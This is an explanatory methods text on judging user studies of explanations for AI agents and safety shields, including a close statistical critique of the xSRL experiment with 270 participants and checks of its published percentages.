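Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation (one was a decision tree with three tests) and a condition with no explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Each of 286 crowd workers saw one condition and answered 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations with help from a virtual assistant, whose suggestions were wrong on five questions. Afterwards, participants filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how understandable and usable the explanations were, and another about trust.

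People who rated the explanations as more understandable also trusted the assistant more, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation between these ratings and the number of right answers was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but only 0.15, so the ratings account for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's ranks. Accuracy, completion time and trust did not differ significantly between the eight conditions.

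The questionnaire did distinguish some of the explanations. On a scale from 30 to 210, people gave an average of 177 to sentences about what would have changed the answer, 164 to the decision tree and 145 to tables of probabilities. But the group that saw no explanation still gave an average of 158, well above the midpoint of 120. Presumably they were rating the assistant or their own performance. A shield study should instead ask people who see no explanation how well they understand the shield.

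Silva and colleagues conclude that explainability improves performance. A correlation across participants can't establish this, particularly because they saw the right answer and their running score after every question. Those who were doing well may have been in a better mood when they reached the questionnaire.

### What ratings are good for

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension in various invented cases. During practice, some received useful explanations, some received empty ones that only restated what they already knew, and some received none. In the test, people given useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty ones. But satisfaction with the assistant differed between these two groups by no more than half a point on a seven-point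 scale.

However, people who made smaller errors rated the practice session and the power of the explanations more highly, with correlations of −0.39 and −0.32 between rating and error. The ratings were therefore somewhat informative about each person, even though they did not distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. Here too, participants had seen their errors before giving their ratings, which probably strengthened the correlations.

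The 200 participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues got no such feedback during the test. They predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves, using highlighting that covered all or part of the region that decided the class. The correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 when the highlighting was fully correct, but most were near zero when it was less accurate. A shield's exact trees resemble the fully correct highlighting, so ratings may be more informative for them than for the approximate explanations in most research. This result was exploratory and came from highlighted curves, so a shield study would have to check it.

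Ratings can be worth collecting even when they don't indicate accuracy. A driver who finds a tree tiresome won't open it, even if it works well in a test. Designers can also learn from low ratings that a working explanation, such as the expected rewards in Ms. Pacman, needs better wording or layout.

Trust ratings are most useful when researchers know how much trust the system deserves. Qian and colleagues had people watch pairs of game clips and rate their trust in each agent from 1 to 5. They called this "trust calibration", but the ratings could show only which agent people trusted more. For the example car, researchers could ask how much people trust the shield at 7 m on a dry road and at 7 m on ice. Someone who understands the shield's limits should give a clearly lower rating for ice, and the difference between the two ratings is a better measure than either rating alone.

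A questionnaire should have several items for each quality it measures, some worded negatively to catch people who agree with everything. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is popular, but Baer and colleagues note that nobody has validated it psychometrically. Silva and colleagues also object that its designers did not intend it for untrained people.

### A model for right and wrong answers

Each answer in a shield study depends on the explanation, the person and the question. A logistic model with random effects estimates all three influences together:

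log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × G + u + v.

P is the probability of a right answer, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. G is 1 for people with the hierarchy and 0 for people with only the video. The random effects are u, the person's general ability, and v, how easy the question is. The model treats people and questions as samples from larger populations and estimates how much ability varies between people and how much easiness varies between questions.

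Suppose β₀ is 0.41 and β₁ is 0.69. An average person facing an average question has a 60 per cent chance of being right with the video and a 75 per cent chance with the hierarchy, because e^0.69 is about 2 and the odds double from 1.5 to 3. For a more able person with u = 1, the chance rises from 80 to 89 per cent. The model multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount, but the gain in percentage points depends on their chance with the video. Researchers should report the percentages as well, because most readers find them easier to interpret than log odds.

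The researchers should also let β₁ vary from question to question. The uncertainty in the average effect then includes the possibility that different questions might have given a different result.

A similar model gives sensitivity and bias for a whole group. Let P now be the probability that a person marks an action as allowed, and let x be ½ for an allowed action and −½ for a blocked one. In the model

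z(P) = b₀ + b₁ × x,

b₁ equals d′ and b₀ equals −c. For the person who accepts 90 per cent of allowed and 50 per cent of blocked actions, b₁ is 1.28 and b₀ is 0.64. Researchers can then add the random effects and terms for the type of explanation. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for models of this kind over separate scores for each person. They also cope better with people who accept every allowed action, since the estimate draws on everyone's answers.

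### Hypotheses, several tests and intervals

A study with four comparisons between groups and five measures involves 20 tests. If the explanations made no difference and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Registering the hypotheses publicly before collecting data prevents researchers from choosing their measure after seeing the results. The registration should name one main measure, the comparisons, the rules for excluding people and the statistical model. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) stated separate hypotheses about correct predictions and ratings, so good ratings could not make up for poor predictions.

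For the main comparisons, Holm's correction loses less statistical power than testing every p-value against the significance level divided by the number of tests. With four tests, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two pass, but only the first would pass under the simpler rule. Baer and colleagues registered five comparisons and did not correct for them, arguing that each answered a separate question. Their significant results would also have remained significant after a correction.

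A confidence interval gives the range of differences consistent with the data, which a significance test alone does not. In the same experiment, accuracy was 6.6 points lower with 85 per cent correct highlighting than with fully correct highlighting. The 95 per cent interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data were consistent with both a serious loss and no loss. Accuracy was an estimated 1.9 points lower with 55 per cent correct highlighting than with 70 per cent, and the interval ran from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 3.2. Neither difference was significant, but the second interval rules out a loss of 10 points, which the researchers had chosen as the smallest that would matter. A shield study can use the same approach to show that the hierarchy is not much worse than the single tree.

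Averages reported alone can make a small study look precise. *CausalXRL* asked people whether the explanations had helped them understand the agents, and reports average ratings of 4.50 for one kind of diagram and 4.63 for another. All nine averages it gives for its diagrams are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding, which suggests that only eight people rated them. If so, the difference between 4.50 and 4.63 amounts to one person choosing a rating one point higher.

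An average can also be far from most participants' scores. With fully correct highlighting, participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues averaged 69 per cent, but many scored close to the guessing rate of 50 and 23 of the 51 scored at least 80. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern that decided the class. For a shield, a plot with one dot per person would show whether a tree helps everyone a little or helps half of its readers a lot and the rest not at all.

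## Judging a finished study: 270 people and the xSRL explanations

The experiment that comes closest to testing explanations of a shield used a different kind of diagram and a simpler kind of shield. In *xSRL* (AAMAS 2025), Shefin, Rahman and colleagues asked 270 people about an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An attacker program replaced some of the agent's actions with harmful ones, and a safety mechanism could protect the agent. The researchers conclude that their combined explanation works better than either of its two parts, and they published enough percentages for readers to check this conclusion.

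### How the graph works

The combined explanation extends *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022), which summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph in which boxes stand for groups of similar states and arrows stand for actions. A user first supplies short descriptions, such as "the car is moving fast", and the software records up to 500 of the agent's steps. It then grows a decision tree that separates the recorded states from artificial points scattered evenly among them, which groups similar recorded states together in the tree's leaves. The software turns each group into a box, labels it with the user's descriptions, and writes on each arrow how likely the action is to lead to the next box.

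A taller tree gives more boxes. The software picks the height with the lowest total of

value error + average entropy of the actions + α × number of boxes.

The value error measures how badly the graph reproduces the future rewards the agent expects. The entropy is high when the agent acts differently in states that share a box. The last term penalises large graphs, so CAPS also uses size as a stand-in for readability. The constant α sets how heavy the penalty is. McCalmon and colleagues report that people identified the agent's state and next action 80 per cent of the time with CAPS graphs, but only 10 per cent with the next best method. But they note that one of the two competing methods doesn't label its boxes in words, which makes it hard to name the state.

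xSRL adds an estimated reward and an estimated risk to the graph. The risk of taking action a in state s is

Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where cₖ is the cost of any safety violation k steps later, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later violations count less. The estimated reward has the same form, with rewards in place of costs. The software averages both over the states in a box.

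This risk assumes that the agent keeps following its own policy, whereas the risk in a shield's usual definition assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible. It is also harder to interpret. If γ is 0.9 and a collision counts as 1, a value of 0.35 could mean a 35 per cent chance of a collision now or a certain collision ten steps later.

In the version with a separate safety policy, the shield checks the action the agent has chosen. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the safety policy chooses a different action. xSRL marks each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy makes most decisions in that box. If a box covers 100 states and the safety policy decides in 55 of them, the reader sees "safety decision" and doesn't learn about the other 45.

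### What the participants did

The experiment compared three explanations:

- the local explanation, which gives the estimated reward and risk at particular moments
- the global explanation, which is a CAPS graph
- the combined explanation, which is an xSRL graph.

Each explanation covered agents with three safety methods. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) describes the first, AdvExRL, which trains one policy to cause as many safety violations as possible, then trains a safety policy to behave as differently from it as possible. The second, RRL-MF, also has a separate safety policy, but trains it on demonstrations. The third, SQRL, trains a single policy for both the task and safety, so its graphs can't show which of two policies made a decision.

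Three explanations and three safety methods make nine conditions, with 30 people in each. The participants were second-year students at the researchers' university and people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. After an introduction in everyday language, they watched three videos, in which the agent succeeded without an attack, failed under attack, and succeeded under attack with a safety mechanism. They then answered questions about an unprotected agent under attack and a protected one:

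- What will the agent probably do in a state with high risk?
- Why did it choose that action?
- Will it reach the goal safely?

A fourth question asked participants which of the two agents was safer and how confident they were in their answer. Participants earned $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

### Is the combined explanation the best?

Shefin and colleagues predicted that people would do better with the combined explanation than with either part alone, for both unprotected and protected agents. The next table gives their results for the first three questions. Ninety people read each explanation, and each person gave three answers about each kind of agent, so every percentage should correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 270.

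| Explanation | Unprotected agents | Right answers | Protected agents | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.14% | 130 | 68.88% | 186 |
| Global | 60.37% | 163 | 73.7% | 199 |
| Combined | 60.37% | 163 | 77.4% | 209 |

For unprotected agents, the combined explanation tied with the global one, so this half of the prediction failed. For protected agents, the combined explanation led by ten answers, or 3.7 percentage points, but the main text includes no significance test. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 95 per cent interval for this difference is about −5 to 12 points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 3.7 points would require almost 1,000 people per explanation instead of the study's 90.

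*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports a much smaller study, with only 20 participants, but it still marks which differences in ratings between its new summaries and a graph-based alternative are statistically significant.

The evidence that graphs work better than the local explanation is stronger. For unprotected agents, people with either graph scored 12 points higher than people with the local explanation, with an interval of about 2 to 22 points under the same assumption. For protected agents, people with the combined explanation scored 8.5 points higher than people with the local one, but the interval just includes zero.

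Shefin and colleagues describe the accuracy of the combined and global explanations as comparable in their introduction, but in their results section they call the combined explanation the most effective and consider their prediction confirmed. The data fit the description in the introduction better. They also say in the introduction that the combined explanation has an advantage in finding and repairing an agent's weaknesses. Their evidence for this comes from simulations in which they used the graph themselves to choose which states to attack, and no participant tried to repair an agent.

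### A number that does not fit

The published results for protected agents also include a breakdown by safety method, in which the entry for the global explanation of RRL-MF, 40.2 per cent, is very probably a misprint. With 90 answers, 36 right ones would give 40.0 per cent and 37 would give 41.1, so 40.2 is impossible. It would also lower the average for the global explanation to 64.5 per cent, but the other table lists 73.7. An entry of 67.8 per cent, or 61 right answers, would fit both tables. The remaining entries all correspond to whole numbers of right answers and agree with the published averages.

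The next table gives the right answers out of 90, with 61 in place of the impossible value.

| Explanation | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL | Total out of 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 67 | 62 | 57 | 186 |
| Global | 72 | 61 | 66 | 199 |
| Combined | 73 | 71 | 65 | 209 |

For RRL-MF, the combined explanation beat the global one by 11 points after correction; the printed number would give 39. This lead accounts for all of the combined explanation's overall advantage, since it was ahead by one answer for AdvExRL and behind by one for SQRL.

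The labels for task and safety decisions might explain this pattern. They are missing from the graphs for SQRL and for unprotected agents, where the combined explanation brought no gain. Where the graphs had labels, people gave 144 right answers out of 180 with the combined explanation and 133 with the global one, a difference of 6 percentage points with an interval of about −4 to 16. The idea is worth testing, but the AdvExRL graphs had labels too, and people did hardly any better with them.

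The researchers also predicted that AdvExRL and RRL-MF, which have separate safety policies, would be easier to understand than SQRL. Over all three explanations, people gave 212 right answers for AdvExRL, 194 for RRL-MF and 188 for SQRL. RRL-MF's total was only six more than SQRL's, and with the global explanation people gave fewer right answers for RRL-MF than for SQRL. People did better with AdvExRL, but it was also the safest agent under attack, which may have made its success easier to predict regardless of its separate policy.

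### Choosing the safer agent

The question about which agent is safer has a right answer, because only one of the two agents had a safety mechanism, although Shefin and colleagues call the question subjective. The table shows how many of the 30 people in each condition chose the agent with the safety mechanism.

| Explanation | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 12 | 28 | 23 | 63 |
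| Global | 25 | 27 | 24 | 76 |
| Combined | 21 | 27 | 25 | 73 |

For AdvExRL, the global explanation led the combined one 25 to 21. The difference is 13 points (interval about −8 to 35), so the data are consistent with anything from a small advantage for the combined explanation to a large one for the global explanation. The results for this question give no reason to prefer the combined explanation.

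Only 12 of the 30 people with the local explanation chose the protected AdvExRL agent. If all 30 had tossed a coin, 12 or fewer would have been right about 18 per cent of the time, so this result is consistent with guessing. Yet 28 of 30 were right about RRL-MF with the same kind of explanation. The moments shown may have mattered. The researchers chose those with the highest estimated risk, when a protected agent could look dangerous even if its safety policy was about to take over.

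The confidence results are harder to use because the text and the table disagree. According to the text, more than half of the people were confident in every condition except the local explanation of AdvExRL. In the table, that condition has 52.6 per cent, while three others have between 42 and 45 per cent. A share of 52.6 per cent is also impossible with 30 people. It would fit 10 out of 19, which suggests that some ratings are missing, but the main text doesn't explain why.

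### What people could have learned without an explanation

Every participant saw the videos before answering, and no group went without an explanation. The videos showed that the agent fails under attack without protection and succeeds with it, so someone who remembered them could answer the third and fourth questions without looking at the explanation.

If the question about the agent's action had four options and the question about its reason had three, a person who guessed on both and used the videos to answer the third question correctly would score (25 + 33 + 100) / 3, or about 53 per cent, on average. People with the local explanation scored 48 per cent for unprotected agents. The real number of options could be different, and nobody can correct the scores for guessing without knowing it.

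The tendency to expect success could also help explain why people scored higher for protected agents. If the right answer to "Will it reach the goal safely?" was "yes" for these agents and "no" for the others, optimistic participants would have scored better on the protected ones whichever explanation they saw.

The published averages also combine three questions that test different things. An average of 77 per cent could come from 77 per cent on each question, or from 90, 90 and 52. Rahman and colleagues did find large differences between questions in an earlier study with a related graph, in which 41 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered eight questions about an agent in the same environment. More than 80 per cent answered each question about the agent's actions correctly, and more than 90 per cent did so when the safety policy was active. Accuracy was low on the two questions about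 why the agent had ended up in danger or avoided it.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the low scores to difficult questions and still conclude that non-technical users can interpret the agent. The scores support this conclusion for predicting the agent's actions, but much less for knowing the reasons behind them. Everyone who got the final question wrong had also made two or three earlier mistakes, which is another reason not to treat one person's answers as independent.

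### How closely the graph matches the agent

Rieder and colleagues' trees match their shields exactly, whereas xSRL graphs are approximations. Shefin and colleagues measured the graphs' fidelity by comparing them with about 2,000 steps of each agent's behaviour. The last column of the table gives a scaled error, where lower is better.

| Agent | Actions matched | Responsible policy matched | Error in estimated risk |
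|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no attack | 63.4% | – | 44.5% |
| Unprotected, under attack | 42.8% | – | 43.1% |
| AdvExRL | 34.25% | 59.2% | 33.2% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 94.7% | 48.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | – | 62.8% |

For the protected agents, the graph gave the right action only about a third of the time, so a participant who read it perfectly and applied it to a random step would usually predict the wrong action. This may be partly because the agent moves in continuous space. If it often acts differently in states that share a box, a single arrow can't match all of its actions. The graph could still show the agent's general route fairly well.

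The labels have a similar problem. In the AdvExRL graphs, they matched the responsible policy for 59.2 per cent of the steps, when a coin toss would be right half the time. The figure for RRL-MF was 94.7 per cent, but the task policy made most of that agent's decisions, so a graph that marked every arrow as a task decision would also score well.

According to the introduction, the error in estimated risk is less than 33.5 per cent, even under attack. This is true only for AdvExRL, and the error for SQRL is almost twice as large.

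People gave more right answers about the protected agents, although those agents' graphs matched fewer actions than the graph of the unprotected agent under attack. The questions may have tested whether people understood the general pattern: the agent heads for the goal, an attack pushes it towards an obstacle, and the safety policy steers it away. They didn't test whether people could predict each step. Knowing the pattern is useful to someone new to the system, but a driver who knows it still can't tell whether the safety policy will take over in the next second.

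The right answer to the question about a high-risk state could be the action on the graph or the action the agent took, so the answer key would show which kind of understanding the scores represent. The nine-page paper doesn't include the key. The places to look for the exact questions, options and graphs are the appendix, which the paper cites for the design of the studies, and the public repository, which it cites for the code.

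The results also provide little evidence of whether people understand what a shield allows, because participants predicted the agent's actions, not which actions the safety mechanism would let through.

### What the study does well

With 270 participants, the experiment is larger than most user studies in this field. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random and gave each person only one kind of explanation. They paid participants for right answers and relied mainly on questions with a correct answer instead of asking people whether they liked the graph.

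Comparing the combined explanation with each of its two parts was also a good choice. If the researchers had tested it only against the local explanation, its 12-point lead for unprotected agents would have looked like a success for the whole method. Because they also tested the global explanation, readers can see that this older graph achieved the same result. Including three safety methods made it possible to check whether a result depended on one agent, and the fidelity scores, though low, let readers judge how far to trust a correct reading of the graph.

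### A checklist for any study of this kind

- **Claim:** Write down who is supposed to understand what, then check that the participants and questions match.
- **Answer key:** Find out whether a right answer agrees with the explanation, the system or the real world. Answer a few questions yourself before you look at the key.
- **Baseline:** Look for a group that had everything except the explanation, including any videos. If there is none, work out what a person could score without it.
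- **Strongest rival:** Compare the new explanation with the best alternative in the study, not the weakest.
- **Counts:** Turn the percentages into numbers of people or answers. If they aren't whole numbers, or two tables disagree, ask the researchers for the data.
- **Uncertainty:** Look for an interval around each important difference, and check that the analysis allows for several answers from the same person.
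- **Separate results:** Check each type of question and each system on its own. An average can hide a question that nearly everyone got wrong.
- **Fidelity:** Ask how often someone who read the explanation perfectly would be right about the system.
- **Dangerous mistakes:** For a shield, look for the rates of false permissions and false blocks. Without them, a high score doesn't show that people know which actions it will stop.
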